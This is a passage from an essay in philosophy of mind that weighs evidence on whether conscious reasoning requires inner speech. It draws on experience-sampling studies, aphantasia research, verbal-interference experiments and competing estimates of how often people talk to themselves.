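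Most of the dispute about the sampled thoughts concerns step 3. Carruthers suggested in 2015 that participants did have imagery, but forgot it because they wrote down only what they were attending to. Krempel replies that they must then have been attending to something non-sensory, which Carruthers's own theory rules out. Carruthers and Prinz hold that a thought becomes conscious only through attention, and that attention works only on sensory areas of the brain. Krempel adds that the studies behind this view of attention used perceptual tasks, which were bound to involve sensory areas.

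Michael Tye and Briggs Wright proposed instead that the noise of the beeper masks the imagery. Krempel counters with a participant who reported inner speech and a separate unsymbolized thought at the same beep. Tye and Wright could answer that the noise masks only faint imagery. Psychologists had a similar disagreement a century ago. Researchers at Würzburg reported thoughts without images, while Edward Titchener's group at Cornell insisted that trained observers could always find at least a faint image. Hurlburt and Akhter think that subjects in both laboratories described the same experience and that only the interpretations differed. They also say that telling an extremely faint image from no image is difficult, if not impossible, and that researchers using DES do not try to do so.

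Abigail's report shows at most that she noticed no imagery. That is probably enough for Krempel, because Abigail was clearly aware of her thought, and an image too faint for her to notice could hardly have made her aware of it.

In *Unsymbolized Thinking, Sensory Awareness, and Mindreading*, Hurlburt (2009) concedes that an unsymbolized thought may well have a subtle sensory side, and he classes it as a perceptual event. This is harder to fit with Krempel's argument. When Hurlburt excluded bodily sensations, he meant only those that are the focus of attention. Someone who picks up a cold can of Coke while silently talking to herself feels the cold, but her experience isn't about it. If Abigail's thought came with sensations of this kind, it is weaker evidence against the claim that conscious thoughts always have something sensory about them, but it is just as strong against the verbal view,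 since a stray sensation is not a word and could not specify Julio's truck.

### What total aphantasia adds

People with aphantasia have little or no visual imagery. In one study that Krempel cites, 34 per cent of them reported no imagery in any of the senses, which she calls total aphantasia. Researchers usually identify aphantasics with a questionnaire that asks people to imagine, say, a rising sun and rate its vividness from 1 to 5.

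Krempel thinks total aphantasics are an even harder case for her opponents than Abigail. Her opponents could say that Abigail missed an image on one occasion, but they would have to say that total aphantasics are always wrong about their own thoughts. A common belief wouldn't explain that mistake, since people generally assume that everyone can picture things. Many aphantasics are surprised to learn that people mean "picture this" literally.

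Experiments support what aphantasics say about their visual imagery. When each eye sees a different pattern, such as red horizontal stripes and green vertical ones, people see one pattern at a time, and most are more likely to see the one they have just imagined. Rebecca Keogh and Joel Pearson found no such effect in aphantasics. In another study, aphantasics had much weaker bodily fear responses than other people when reading frightening stories, though not when looking at frightening pictures. Nobody had asked them to imagine anything while reading, so they were probably not just refusing to.

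The objective tests available to Krempel in early 2023 all concerned vision, so the evidence that total aphantasics lack auditory imagery was still self-report. Some total aphantasics say that they think in words. Nicholas Watkins, for example, describes being aware of "'unheard' words that carry thoughts", which Krempel counts as inner speech without auditory imagery. If she is right, Watkins is a counterexample to Carruthers and Prinz, who hold that inner speech requires imagery, but his worded thoughts are not evidence against the verbal view. A total aphantasic is evidence against that view only if they also have conscious thoughts without unheard words.

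Step 4 also needs support. Krempel points out that aphantasics score slightly higher on IQ tests than people with extremely vivid imagery, match other people on some tests of working memory, and often live for decades without noticing anything unusual. But good scores do not show that the thinking was conscious. Researchers also usually select aphantasics by their visual imagery, so many of those studied may have ordinary inner speech. A total aphantasic's account of how they solved a particular problem, checked against their mistakes, would be better evidence.

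Still, if Krempel's opponents accept that total aphantasics have no imagery, they have to say that these people never have a thought they can report or use in planning, except perhaps when they talk aloud or write. That is very hard to believe of people who seem to plan and discuss their lives like everyone else. The reports are good evidence for conscious thought without imagery, at least if "conscious" means available for report and reasoning, but weaker evidence for conscious thought without words.

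### Observation or self-interpretation

The rival explanation of the sampled reports is self-interpretation. In *How we know our own minds*, Carruthers (2009) treats it as the source of people's knowledge of their own attitudes, such as beliefs and decisions. In 1996 he had applied this idea to Diane, one of Hurlburt's participants, whose beeper sounded while she was looking at a box of cereal in a supermarket. She reported wondering, without words, whether to buy it, and thinking that she didn't usually eat breakfast, that the cereal might go to waste, and that it cost money. Carruthers argued that anyone who knew Diane's habits could have guessed all this by watching her. He thought she made the same guess about herself when the beeper sounded, too quickly to notice.

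Krempel replies that Diane reported more than she needed to explain why she was standing there, since she also reported thinking that she disliked buying her own groceries because the decisions were too hard. Evelyn could simply have said that she was watching an advertisement. In Abigail's case, even Carruthers accepts that nothing she was doing suggested she was thinking about Julio's truck. He suggests that she had silently asked herself the question just before the beep, and that only the belief that she was wondering about it remained. He may be right, but DES covers only the moment of the beep, so the reports cannot confirm or refute this.

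Hurlburt and Akhter argue instead that people who were guessing would guess something plausible, but many participants think that a wordless thought is impossible. Evelyn sounded helpless as she described her wordless thought, but she kept to her description even though the interviewer had offered words and pictures as alternatives. Diane could simply have said that she felt uneasy about the price. New participants do make the sort of mistake that Carruthers describes, but they typically report inner speech and later withdraw the report. In the 2009 commentary, Hurlburt adds that beginners sometimes say they directly observed an attitude, then decide under questioning that it was only in the background. They don't retreat in this way from reports of unsymbolized thoughts.

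This reply is weaker than it looks, because Carruthers doesn't have to claim that anyone guessed "unsymbolized thinking". Evelyn might have guessed only that she was wondering about the price. When the interviewer asked about words and pictures, she would have looked for some, found none, and honestly said so. She would have been just as embarrassed and just as steady under questioning.

Another finding is harder for Carruthers to explain. In their reply to Persaud, Hurlburt and Akhter say that about a quarter of the moments sampled from 30 students contained nothing that could reasonably be called a thought. If a beep and an interview were enough to make people invent plausible thoughts, people should rarely report having none.

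Hurlburt and Akhter also object that someone could dismiss reports of inner speech in the same way. Carruthers exempts images, including images of speech, but Lurz argues in *Feigning introspective blindness for thought* (2009) that Carruthers's reasons for this exemption apply equally to thoughts.

Hurlburt does agree with Carruthers about attitudes, saying that in thirty years of sampling, trained participants have almost never directly observed one. This is hard to reconcile with his own examples, because philosophers usually count wondering and deciding as attitudes, and Abigail was wondering. Perhaps she was directly aware only of the question about the car and the truck, and inferred that she was wondering about it. If the same is true of judgments, Tomas could be directly aware of the thought that the train is too late but not of judging that it is. Carruthers conceded in 1996 that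 silent sentences raise the same problem.

Krempel also has a reply that works even if Carruthers is right about self-interpretation. If Abigail inferred that she was wondering about Julio's truck, she now has a belief about herself that is not in words or images, and that she can remember and report. By the standard of access, that belief is itself a conscious thought without words.

This is a good argument against the claim that all conscious thoughts need imagery, but it is less useful for claims about reasoning. If Diane formed her belief only when the beeper sounded, the belief came too late to help her decide about the cereal. She would have been conscious of a thought about her deliberation, but not of the deliberation itself.

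### Evidence that could separate the two accounts

To test the two accounts, researchers need cases in which a person's thought differs from what an observer would guess. Carruthers's split-brain patient, who made up the explanation that he was going to fetch a Coke, is one such case. Researchers could look for others by giving ordinary people sums to do silently, interrupting them at random, and asking what they had just been thinking. If someone reports thinking of a wrong subtotal without words or images, and their final answer is wrong by the same amount, they were probably not guessing from their circumstances.

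Carruthers's suggestion about Abigail needs a different test, because her inner speech would have come before the beep. Participants could repeat a word aloud for some time before the beep, which makes it hard to talk silently to oneself. If unsymbolized thoughts are left over from silent sentences, they should become rarer or vaguer.

People could still be interpreting mental images, so total aphantasics would be the best participants. If they are lying still in a dark, quiet room, they have very little behaviour and no imagery to interpret. On Carruthers's account, they should often have no idea what they are thinking. If they gave detailed reports that their later answers confirmed, it would be hard to keep explaining the reports as self-interpretation. In their reply to Persaud, Hurlburt and Akhter welcome laboratory tests in principle, but want careful descriptions of the experience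 to guide the tests.

### Whether one wordless thought is enough

Even if Abigail is right about her experience, wondering which vehicle Julio will drive is not reasoning. Some philosophers and linguists think that language is needed when one thought has to lead to another. According to *‘What the…!’ The role of inner speech in conscious thought*, Ray Jackendoff holds that only language lets people experience chains of reasoning. José Luis Bermúdez holds that to reason properly, people must consider how their thoughts bear on one another, which they can do consciously only if the thoughts are in sentences. His reason is that all the propositional thoughts people find by introspection are in a natural language. Abigail's report contradicts this, so Bermúdez would have to explain it in something like the way Carruthers does.

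The paper also objects that inner speech often consists of fragments such as "the meeting!", which need as much interpretation as a picture or a map. A chairperson can tell a speaker to stop by saying "no time" or by pointing at her watch, and the paper suggests that images can make people aware of their thoughts just as well as words can. This is a reasonable defence of reasoning in images, but it doesn't help someone who claims to reason with neither words nor images.

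Two of the sampled thoughts come close to wordless reasoning of that kind. Charlene was planning a statistics lecture and deciding between real census data and a made-up set she had used before. She weighed the advantage of real data against the time it would take to explain, without words or images. Diane's thought that the cereal might go to waste seems to depend on her thought that she rarely ate breakfast, which makes it the closest thing to an inference in these examples. Both women were considering reasons for a choice, but neither report includes a conclusion.

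It is also unclear whether Diane moved from one thought to the other or had both in mind together. Hurlburt and Akhter say that an unsymbolized thought typically arrives all at once, without the beginning and end that a sentence has, and that people can have more than one at a time. For example, while Dorothy was thinking about her feet, she was also thinking, again without words, that she should throw her dirty clothes on the pile.

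But DES is badly suited to finding any inference, because it samples a single moment and an inference takes at least two thoughts, usually one after the other. If the beeper had sounded as Ines, the traveller who talks to herself, said "five past, no good", the sample would have missed her decision to take the other train. The lack of a clear wordless inference in these samples is therefore only weak evidence that people cannot make one.

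Tomas said that the direct train "came out past eleven" and that the other "left some room". Each of these could have been an unsymbolized thought, and under Hurlburt and Akhter's description, one such thought could lead to another. To find out whether it did, an interviewer would have to ask Tomas about the whole decision and establish that he considered the second train because he had ruled out the first.

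## The view that inner speech is one tool among several

Supporters of the tool view can agree that inner speech helps people think, but they hold that other things could help in the same way. They have to explain how words help, and then show that people can often get the same help from a picture, an object on the table or a sign on the page. The evidence for the second part comes mostly from experiments that keep a person's speech system busy while they do something else.

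### From talking with others to talking to oneself

The Russian psychologist Lev Vygotsky thought that inner speech begins as conversation. In his account, as *A Penny for Your Thoughts* explains it, infants take part in social exchanges from birth and use language in them as they learn to talk. Children later use the words that once controlled other people's behaviour to control their own. Suppose a father tells his daughter to look for the corner pieces of a jigsaw. At four, alone with the puzzle, she may say "corners" aloud, and a few years later she may say it only in her head. The audible stage, called private speech, occurs mainly in the preschool and early school years.

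Dennett's hominids also went from asking others to muttering to silence, but they are a conjecture, whereas anyone can hear a four-year-old talking to herself. Vygotsky also put more weight on action. When the girl says "corners", she is telling herself what to do next, as is Ines, the traveller who talks to herself all day, when she says "Right, platform four". Vygotsky thought that only some thinking was verbal. In *Thought and Language* (1934), he pictured thought and speech as two overlapping circles, with verbal thought only in the overlap.

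Charles Fernyhough and Ben Alderson-Day have developed the account for adults. In Fernyhough's model, inner speech can be expanded, with full sentences and the give-and-take of conversation, or condensed to a fragment that carries the sense of a sentence. People under stress or facing a hard problem may return from condensed to expanded inner speech, or start talking aloud. In a 2015 review, Alderson-Day and Fernyhough conclude that inner speech serves important functions even though people vary in it. They trace some of these functions to its origins in childhood and others to the resources it shares with other processes. Someone who silently repeats a phone number, for example, uses the speech system as a memory store.

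Fernyhough and Borghi call inner speech a cognitive tool in the title of their paper, *Inner speech as language process and cognitive tool*, and say that many people, but not all, report it. The developmental story is compatible with this view, since a girl who learned to find the corners by telling herself to may later look for them without telling herself anything.

### Words as things to hold and inspect

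*Magic words* (1998), a chapter by the philosopher Andy Clark, compares words with sextants, maps and slide rules. A slide rule turns a hard multiplication into the easier job of seeing where two marks line up. Clark thinks that words also turn problems into forms that suit the brain better. A sentence is easier to examine than a passing thought because it is a stable object that people can repeat and check. Once Ines has said "five past, no good", she can ask herself whether she allowed the right time for the walk. Clark (2006) suggests that using words to examine other words in this way makes "thinking about thinking" possible, and that this ability may require language.

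That last suggestion is stronger than the tool view requires. Even if it is right, the language doesn't have to be silent, since Ines could check her reasoning just as well by writing it down or explaining it to a friend.

Clark proposes that words complement the brain's own ways of representing things. Hearing or rehearsing a word activates other mental resources, but the word also contributes something as a word. The philosopher Wheeler explains this with Clark's comparison to scissors, which let people do more than their bare hands can without giving them new hands. Similarly, language adds to the brain's basic resources without changing what kind of resources they are. Clark's position falls between two more familiar ones. One is that the brain translates words into its own code and then works with the translation. The other is that people think in English or another natural language,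 an idea that Clark (2006), in *Material Symbols*, calls tempting but "thoroughly elusive". Clark (2005), in *Word, Niche and Super-Niche*, nevertheless says that language radically transforms the human mind. This is consistent with his proposal if language transforms what people can do while the brain still works in the same basic way.

### Labels and categories

Gary Lupyan, one of the psychologists who coined "anendophasia", writes in *Linguistically Modulated Perception and Cognition* (2012) that labels very quickly affect how people sort things, tell them apart by sight and even notice that they are there. His label-feedback hypothesis is that a word, once active, feeds back into perception and temporarily strengthens the features typical of its category. Because the effect is temporary, a person whose speech system is busy may lose it.

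Tolins and Colunga (2014), in *How words anchor categorization*, report that people learn categories faster when the categories have labels, and that the results last better. But Lupyan says in *Some Past and Present Projects* that calling a chair "chair" makes it harder to remember whether one has seen that particular chair before. One would expect this if the word makes the chair seem more like chairs in general. Lupyan and Bergen describe the effect as reducing a space with many continuous dimensions to one with fewer, more discrete dimensions.

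Reasoning often benefits from such a reduction. Ines's train would leave her five minutes short, and "no good" turns that into a verdict she can use in the next step. Tomas, the traveller who says he has no inner speech, described the other train as leaving "some room", which keeps more of the detail but might be harder to build on. If so, labels would be useful for reasoning but not necessary for it. Slivac, Hagoort and Flecken, in *Cognitive and Neural Mechanisms of Linguistic Influence on Perception*, agree that language can change perception but say that researchers still dispute how, so the general finding is more secure than Lupyan's explanation of it.

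### What the tool view predicts

If inner speech is one tool among several, people should do worse without it on tasks that depend on the sounds of words, such as judging rhymes, or that require them to remind themselves what to do next. They should do about as well as before when another strategy works. A substitute, such as a written reminder, should make the drop in performance smaller. Because people choose different tools, two people who are equally good at a task might differ greatly in how much worse they do when they cannot talk to themselves.

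If all conscious reasoning is inner speech, disrupting a person's inner speech should impair their conscious reasoning on every subject. Good performance on some tasks would not strictly refute this view, because its defenders could say that the person reasoned unconsciously. But they would have to say this more often as the list of unimpaired tasks grew.

### Keeping the speech system busy

Researchers test these predictions with verbal interference. In the most common version, articulatory suppression, a participant keeps repeating a word such as "the" while doing the main task. If the participant does worse on that task, inner speech may have been helping with it.

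But doing two things at once is usually harder than doing one, so experimenters also have people do the main task while tapping a foot, copying a rhythm or remembering a visual pattern. If talking impairs performance more than the control task does, only the difference is evidence about language.

The comparison works only if the two extra tasks are equally demanding. *What the online manipulation of linguistic activity can tell us about language* (Perry and Lupyan, 2013) gives an example from studies in which participants have to work out that someone else holds a false belief. Newton and de Villiers found that verbal interference disrupted this reasoning and non-verbal interference did not, which suggested that people need language to think about other people's beliefs. When Dungan and Saxe matched the two kinds of interference more closely for difficulty, both were similarly disruptive.

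### Switching between adding and subtracting

Emerson and Miyake (2003), in *The role of inner speech in task switching*, tested whether people use inner speech to remind themselves what to do next. Participants worked through lists of numbers on paper. On some lists they did the same operation every time, and on others they alternated between adding and subtracting. An experimenter timed them with a stopwatch. Alternating takes longer, and the extra time is the switch cost:

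switch cost = time for the alternating list − average time for the two single-operation lists

Suppose, for illustration, that the single-operation lists take 60 seconds and the alternating list takes 75, a difference of 15 seconds. If repeating a word slowed every list by ten seconds, the difference would still be 15. A larger difference therefore means that repeating the word interferes with alternating in particular, and not just with arithmetic or writing down answers.

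In the first experiment, articulatory suppression greatly increased the switch cost. In three more experiments, Emerson and Miyake varied the cues that showed which operation came next, the difficulty of the tasks, and the number of tasks people switched between. Only the cues changed the size of the effect. Suppression increased the switch cost especially when the page had no cues and participants had to keep track of the alternation themselves. Plus and minus signs reduced this effect more than colours did, presumably because people still have to remember what a colour stands for. Emerson and Miyake conclude that people use inner speech to cue themselves by recalling the sound of a name for the next task.

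If suppression had simply used up general mental capacity, it should have done more harm when the tasks were harder, but it did not. In a later experiment that fits the same explanation, reported in *Inner speech as a retrieval aid for task goals*, Miyake, Emerson and colleagues (2004) gave people cues in an unpredictable order. They found that suppression did not increase the switch cost when the cue was a full word, since the screen had already supplied the word that people would otherwise have said to themselves.

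Researchers disagree somewhat about what the silent word does. *The phonological loop in task alternation and task repetition* tests the idea that people use the phonological loop, the part of working memory that stores the sounds of words, to keep the current task ready for use. If so, suppression should reduce the advantage of repeating a task, and the experiments supported this prediction. Inner speech might then help people hold on to the current task as well as recall the next one. It would serve as a reminder in both cases, so the tool view is compatible with either account.

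Laurent, Millot and colleagues (2016), in *Inner Speech sustains Predictable Task Switching*, tried to measure inner speech directly instead of blocking it. They placed electrodes over the throat muscles of 32 students who were adding or subtracting 3. The muscle signal was larger when the students alternated between the two operations, and the increase was about twice as large when the problems had no plus or minus signs. In a second experiment, 23 students did each operation twice before switching, and the signs made no difference. Most of the increase came from working on a list that mixed the two operations, and very little came from the switches themselves, which suggests that the students used inner speech mainly to keep track of where they were in the sequence.

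These recordings are weaker evidence than they look, because the measure adds up muscle activity over the whole time a person takes to answer. In the second experiment, the average signal was 16 per cent higher for repeated operations on mixed lists than for single-operation lists, but the average answering time was also 15 per cent longer, so the muscles may just have been active for longer.

An experiment on long sums by Vallée-Tourangeau, Sirota and Vallée-Tourangeau provides better evidence that people can replace inner speech. Some participants had to keep their hands down, while others could move numbered tokens around. Repeating "the", which suppresses inner speech, impaired performance more among those who kept their hands down. The others could see where they had got to, so they had less need to keep saying it to themselves. Maths anxiety also predicted how much suppression impaired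 performance, but only when people could not use the tokens.

### What a hundred experiments add up to

In *Verbal interference paradigms* (2023), Nedergaard, Wallentin and Lupyan reviewed 101 studies that used verbal interference and had at least one control task. They left out research with a clinical, neurological or developmental focus. They concluded that silent language probably helps people remember and categorise things that have ready names. It also seems to help when people use it to cue themselves, for instance to hold back a response or remember which task they are doing, and when it gives them a mental workspace, as in arithmetic.

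They found less evidence that language helps people reason about things that are visually detailed or hard to name, understand other people's minds, or combine information from different senses or systems. The last finding somewhat weakens the case for Carruthers's theory that sentences link the mind's modules, because the wider literature gives limited support to the experiment with the coloured wall.

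This pattern is close to what the tool view predicts. The reviewers who describe it include Lupyan, whose own theory gives words a large role in perception and thought, so they are unlikely to have been looking for reasons to dismiss language.

The findings on reasoning are easy to overstate, however. Words are of little use in working out which intricate shape completes a pattern, and most supporters of the verbal view would not expect otherwise. Problems about things with names, such as trains and appointments, are more relevant. The review's findings on memory, self-cueing and arithmetic suggest that inner speech often helps with these problems, since choosing a train, for example, requires all three. The review therefore counts against the claim that all conscious reasoning is verbal more than against restricted versions of the verbal view.

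### What interference can and cannot show

Interference experiments let researchers compare the same person's performance when their speech system is free and when it is occupied. Nedergaard and Lupyan's 2024 study instead compared different people, some with more inner speech and some with less. Those groups might also have differed in other ways, and the people with little inner speech had had a lifetime to find other methods. A participant who has to start repeating "the" has had no time to adapt. If their performance drops more than it does with foot tapping, they were probably using speech for the task before they started repeating the word.

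If people do worse at a task when their inner speech is blocked, it doesn't follow that they needed it. Someone who always writes with their right hand will write badly if suddenly made to use their left, and interference experiments rarely give people months to practise. If people do just as well, the result is also ambiguous, because repeating "the" may leave some inner speech intact, especially the condensed kind, and a person can fit a silent word between two spoken ones. *Variability and methodological choices in articulatory suppression tasks*, a 2026 review, points out that researchers use many versions of the task, and some probably block inner speech better than others.

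Interference may also affect more than speech. *Language and Thought in the Motion Domain* (Feinmann, 2020) mentions research in which talking on a mobile phone impaired people's driving as badly as being drunk. Nobody takes this as evidence that driving relies on inner speech. A conversation takes far more attention than repeating one word, but the example shows why a drop in performance is not enough evidence on its own. Even with a well-matched control task, repeating a word occupies verbal memory as well as inner speech. If someone then loses track of a subtotal, the repetition may have disrupted their memory of it and not their ability to calculate it.

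Finally, these experiments measure speed and errors, so they don't show whether people were aware of their steps. Interrupting people midway through their sums, as in the test suggested for unsymbolized thoughts, would help find out.

### Whether a tool can be part of the thinking

A defender of the verbal view might accept all of this and still object to the word "tool". Ines talks her way through the whole choice. Without her sentences, little might be left that we could recognise as her reasoning, so they seem to be part of it. Clark would find it hard to disagree. His 2006 essay gives words an "irreducible role" in thought, and he is known for arguing that a notebook or a phone can become part of a person's mind if the person relies on it in the right way. If he is right, silent sentences can surely be part of it too.

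Supporters of the tool view can accept this with little change to their view. When someone does long division on paper, the written numerals are plausibly part of the calculation. Someone else can do the same division on an abacus, so division does not require written numerals. In the same way, Ines's sentences could be part of her reasoning while Tomas reaches the same conclusion by reasoning without sentences. The constitutive claim would then be true of Ines but not of Tomas, so the universal claim would be false.

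The defender can still say that some kinds of reasoning have no non-verbal tool like the abacus. The experiments on cues do not rule this out, because a silent "plus" is only an instruction, and a plus sign on the page can give the same instruction without being a thought. "Five past is too late" is a judgment, and the next step in the reasoning depends on it. Ines could write "11:05" on her hand instead of repeating the time to herself, but she would still have to realise that 11:05 is too late. Experiments that replace a reminder do not show whether she needs words for that.

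## How often people experience inner speech

Estimates of how often people talk to themselves in ordinary life differ enormously. *Measuring the Frequency of Inner-Experience Characteristics by Self-Report* (Heavey, Moynihan and colleagues, 2019) quotes one claim that "Human beings talk to themselves every moment of the waking day", and contrasts it with a sampling study in which the figure was 28 per cent. The argument from variation depends on some people rarely or never having inner speech, so it would fail if the first claim were true.

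Most of the low figures come from descriptive experience sampling (DES), Hurlburt's beeper method, so how much to trust them depends on how the method works.

### From the beep to the interview

John Stuart Mill suggested that people could study a mental event by recalling it while the memory was still fresh. William James was less hopeful, and compared introspection to trying to turn up a gas lamp fast enough to see the dark. Hurlburt and colleagues reply that a flash photograph can capture what happens in the dark, and they offer Descriptive Experience Sampling (DES), a four-step method, as a modern version of Mill's proposal.

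1. Participants carry a beeper while they go about their day. It sounds at random, about six times in a sampling day.
2. At each beep, they try to catch whatever they were experiencing in the last instant before the sound, and they jot down notes about it.
3. Within 24 hours, the interviewers go through each sample with them and try to establish what was in their experience at that instant and what was not.
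4. They repeat all this on further days, typically between three and eight.

Participants repeat the task over multiple days because beginners are bad at it. On the first day, they say that the beep startled them, which happened too late to count, or that they had felt grumpy all day, or that they always talk to themselves. Interviewers discard the first day's reports and treat that day as practice.

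Beginners also mean different things by the same words. *Investigating Pristine Inner Experience* (Hurlburt and Heavey, 2015) describes three people who say "I was thinking". Alice means that she was speaking silently in her own voice, Betty that she was seeing a picture, and Carol that she had a sensation in her heart or stomach and was aware of no thought. "I was saying to myself that…" is just as ambiguous. Someone who reports saying to himself that a man is a jerk may only have been angry, and someone who reports saying to herself that a phone case is cool may have been drawn to its sparkly blue color.

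When a participant uses a phrase like this, the interviewer asks for the exact words. Many participants can't supply any. The interviewer tells them that's fine, but that it would be good to know the words if they are saying something at a later beep. Often they don't report inner speech again. Interviewers are supposed to ask about whatever the participant was experiencing, without looking for any particular kind of experience. As of 2013, nobody had run a DES study aimed specifically at inner speech.

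DES also counts only what a person is focused on, so it did not count the mug in Evelyn's hand as part of her experience. Hurlburt and Heavey admit that the boundary isn't sharp. If people sometimes have faint inner speech while attending to something else, DES would tend to leave that out too.

### The survey of thirty students

Heavey and Hurlburt (2008) used DES to describe ten random moments from each of 30 participants, whom they selected from a stratified sample of college students. Five kinds of experience each occurred in about a quarter of the moments:

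- inner speech;
- inner seeing, which is picturing something that isn't there;
- unsymbolized thinking;
- feelings, in the sense of emotions;
- sensory awareness, which is attending to a sensation for its own sake, as Ellen did with the red and blue of the police lights while she inwardly yelled about the sirens.

A single moment can include more than one of these.

The students differed widely in how often they had each kind, so an average of a quarter is a poor description of any one person. *Exploring the Ecological Validity of Thinking on Demand* (Hurlburt, Alderson-Day and colleagues, 2016) gives the range for inner speaking as near zero to near 100 per cent. Carruthers had quoted a narrower range, 7 to 80 per cent, from Hurlburt's early samples.

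These figures cover inner speaking but not inner hearing, in which a person seems to hear words rather than speak them. Including inner hearing would probably not change the figures much for most people. In the 2016 study, it was appreciably frequent for only one of the five participants.

### What ten beeps can show about one person

Ten samples are enough to help estimate a group average, but they say little about an individual. If inner speech is present in a proportion *p* of someone's waking moments, and the samples are independent, the chance that all ten miss it is

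(1 − *p*)¹⁰

If a student has no inner speech in ten samples, the upper limit for their true rate, at 95 per cent confidence, is about 26 per cent, because a student with that rate would have a 5 per cent chance of this result. That is roughly the average for the whole group, so a student who reported no inner speech in the 2008 survey could have been typical.

More samples bring the limit down, but slowly. The table assumes six usable beeps a day and a waking day of 16 hours.

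| Samples, all without inner speech | Sampling days | Highest true rate at 95% confidence | Inner speech per day at that rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 2 | 26% | about 4 hours |
| 48 | 8 | 6% | just under 1 hour |
| 60 | 10 | 5% | about 47 minutes |
| 287 | 48 | 1% | 10 minutes |

The second row shows about the most samples that the usual procedure provides after interviewers discard the first day. These limits are also too low, because samples from the same day surely resemble each other. If someone spends a whole sampling day at the beach with friends, all six samples describe the same kind of day.

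If all 30 students had inner speech at exactly 26 per cent of moments, each would have a 5 per cent chance of showing none in ten moments. One or two of them would probably show none, and the chance of at least one doing so is nearly 80 per cent. A few zeros should therefore be expected even if the students did not differ.

Chance in the sampling can't plausibly explain scores near 100 per cent, however. If everyone's true rate were 26 per cent, the probability that even one of the 30 people would have inner speech in eight or more of their ten samples would be about one in sixty. At least some of the variation that Heavey and Hurlburt describe must therefore be real.

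Even if some people have inner speech far more often than average, those below the average need not be near zero. Suppose six of the students had a true rate of 70 per cent and the other 24 had a rate of 15 per cent. The average would again be 26 per cent, and about five students would have no inner speech in any of their ten samples, even though each talked to themselves for more than two hours a day. Researchers would need to follow a person for weeks to show that they essentially never have inner speech.

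### Waking moments and moments of reasoning

Even a very good estimate of how often someone experiences inner speech overall would not be enough to test the verbal view, which is about how often inner speech is present during conscious reasoning. A person might do all their reasoning in ten minutes of inner speech a day, and it would take nearly 300 samples, all without inner speech, to rule this out.

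How often someone has inner speech limits how much of their reasoning can be in inner speech. If someone consciously reasons in 10 per cent of their waking moments and has inner speech in only 5 per cent, at least half of their reasoning moments must be without it. But if they have inner speech in 25 per cent, which is about average, it could be present in all, some or none of their reasoning moments.

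People who rarely experience inner speech could provide evidence against the claim that conscious reasoning is verbal, but researchers would need to know how often those people reason. DES interviewers classify samples by what the experience was like, not by what the person was using it for. They could ask, but a single moment rarely shows whether someone was working toward a conclusion. Interrupting people during mental arithmetic, the test suggested for unsymbolized thoughts, would be more efficient.

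### Questionnaires give much higher figures

Heavey and colleagues wrote a questionnaire to measure the same five kinds of experience more easily, with two questions about each. For inner speech, 260 psychology students marked one line, from "never" to "always", to show how often they talked to themselves in their inner voice, and another, from "none" to "all", to show how much of their inner experience was inner speech. Their answers averaged 68.3 per cent across both lines. The same students averaged 67.2 on an older questionnaire, which also counts talking aloud.

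Students' marks on the line for how much of their experience was inner speech averaged 65.9. The students are more likely to have had a percentage in mind here than on the line from "never" to "always", where a mark seven-tenths of the way along could just mean "quite often".

The students gave high figures for nearly everything, putting feelings at 74 per cent, inner seeing at 66, sensory awareness at 62 and unsymbolized thinking at 38. With inner speech, these add up to 308 per cent, which would mean that about three of the five are going on at once in a typical moment. In DES samples the total is roughly 125 per cent. People may well have more of these experiences at once than DES suggests, but it seems more likely that people who can easily remember doing something conclude that they do it most of the time.

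The 260 students were not the ones who had carried beepers in 2008, so the two sets of figures might have differed because the samples were different. *Measuring the Frequency of Inner-Experience Characteristics* (Hurlburt, Heavey and colleagues, 2021) reports three studies that compare the methods directly. The questionnaire figures were two to four times as high as the DES figures, and the researchers call the two sets of estimates irreconcilable.

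People seem to overestimate how often they experience inner speech partly because they are asked to generalise. Alderson-Day and Fernyhough's students reported less of it when an app prompted them at particular moments, even without interviews.

Questionnaires can still be useful for comparing people. Hurlburt and Heavey themselves allow that they can be valid and useful, though not as descriptions of experience. If everyone overstated their inner speech by the same amount, the ranking would still be right, but if people overstated it by very different amounts, the ranking would be wrong too. The answers of the 260 students hint at this second problem. Two questions about inner speech were meant to ask the same thing in different words, but the correlation between the answers was only 0.33. A researcher who uses a questionnaire like this to pick out people with little inner speech will probably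 pick some of the wrong people.

### Do people speak the words when they read silently?

The largest disagreement is about silent reading. Hurlburt's *On Investigating Inner Experience* compares two studies from 2018. In one, Moore and the philosopher Eric Schwitzgebel had 1,233 people read online, and in their largest experiment about 59 per cent reported inner speech. In the other, Vincent Brouwers, Hurlburt and their colleagues found that readers were inwardly speaking the text in only 3 per cent of samples.

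Moore and Schwitzgebel gave each participant a poem, a descriptive story or a story with dialogue, and sounded one beep between 30 and 90 seconds in. The passage then vanished, and participants answered yes, no or "maybe / don't know" when asked whether they had experienced inner speech in the split second before the beep. The type of passage made little difference to their answers. On an earlier questionnaire, participants had reported hearing an inner voice, on average, somewhat more than half the time when they read.

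Brouwers and colleagues had only 16 participants, who first did four days of ordinary Descriptive Experience Sampling (DES), with an hour-long interview each day. They then read short stories by F. Scott Fitzgerald and Ernest Hemingway, and the first beep came perhaps 15 minutes into the reading.

Hurlburt thinks that most of Moore and Schwitzgebel's participants gave unreliable answers, for the same reasons that DES interviewers discard the first day's reports. He adds that participants had to read the question before answering it, and if they silently spoke its words, they may have reported that inner speech instead of any they had while reading the story. A large sample doesn't correct this kind of error, because every participant is likely to make it.

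His explanation is plausible, but the two figures measure somewhat different things. The 3 per cent covers only people who were speaking the words of the text. Brouwers and colleagues also found readers who were focusing on particular words from the story, silently commenting on it, or talking to themselves about something unrelated. Moore and Schwitzgebel's examples of an inner voice included hearing the characters speak. A reader who heard Gatsby's voice, or thought "oh no" in words, could properly have answered yes to their question but would not be counted in the 3 per cent.

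Some of the difference between the two studies may reflect a real difference in how often people speak the words inwardly as they read. Half a minute into a strange passage, knowing that questions are coming, people may well read carefully and say the words to themselves, whereas fifteen minutes into a good story they may have stopped. Researchers could test this by giving the short passages to trained participants and the long stories to untrained ones. At present the studies differ in training, length, timing and the question asked, so one can't tell which matters most.

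If 3 per cent is about right, people can consciously follow one complicated sentence after another without silently speaking them, so understanding a sentence doesn't require repeating it to oneself. Reading this way still wouldn't be wordless thinking, because the reader has the words on the page. A supporter of the tool view would expect this result, since the page already does what inner speech might otherwise do. Someone who holds the verbal view could accept it too, because following Hemingway's sentences is not the same as working something out for oneself.

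### Whether the interviews change the answers

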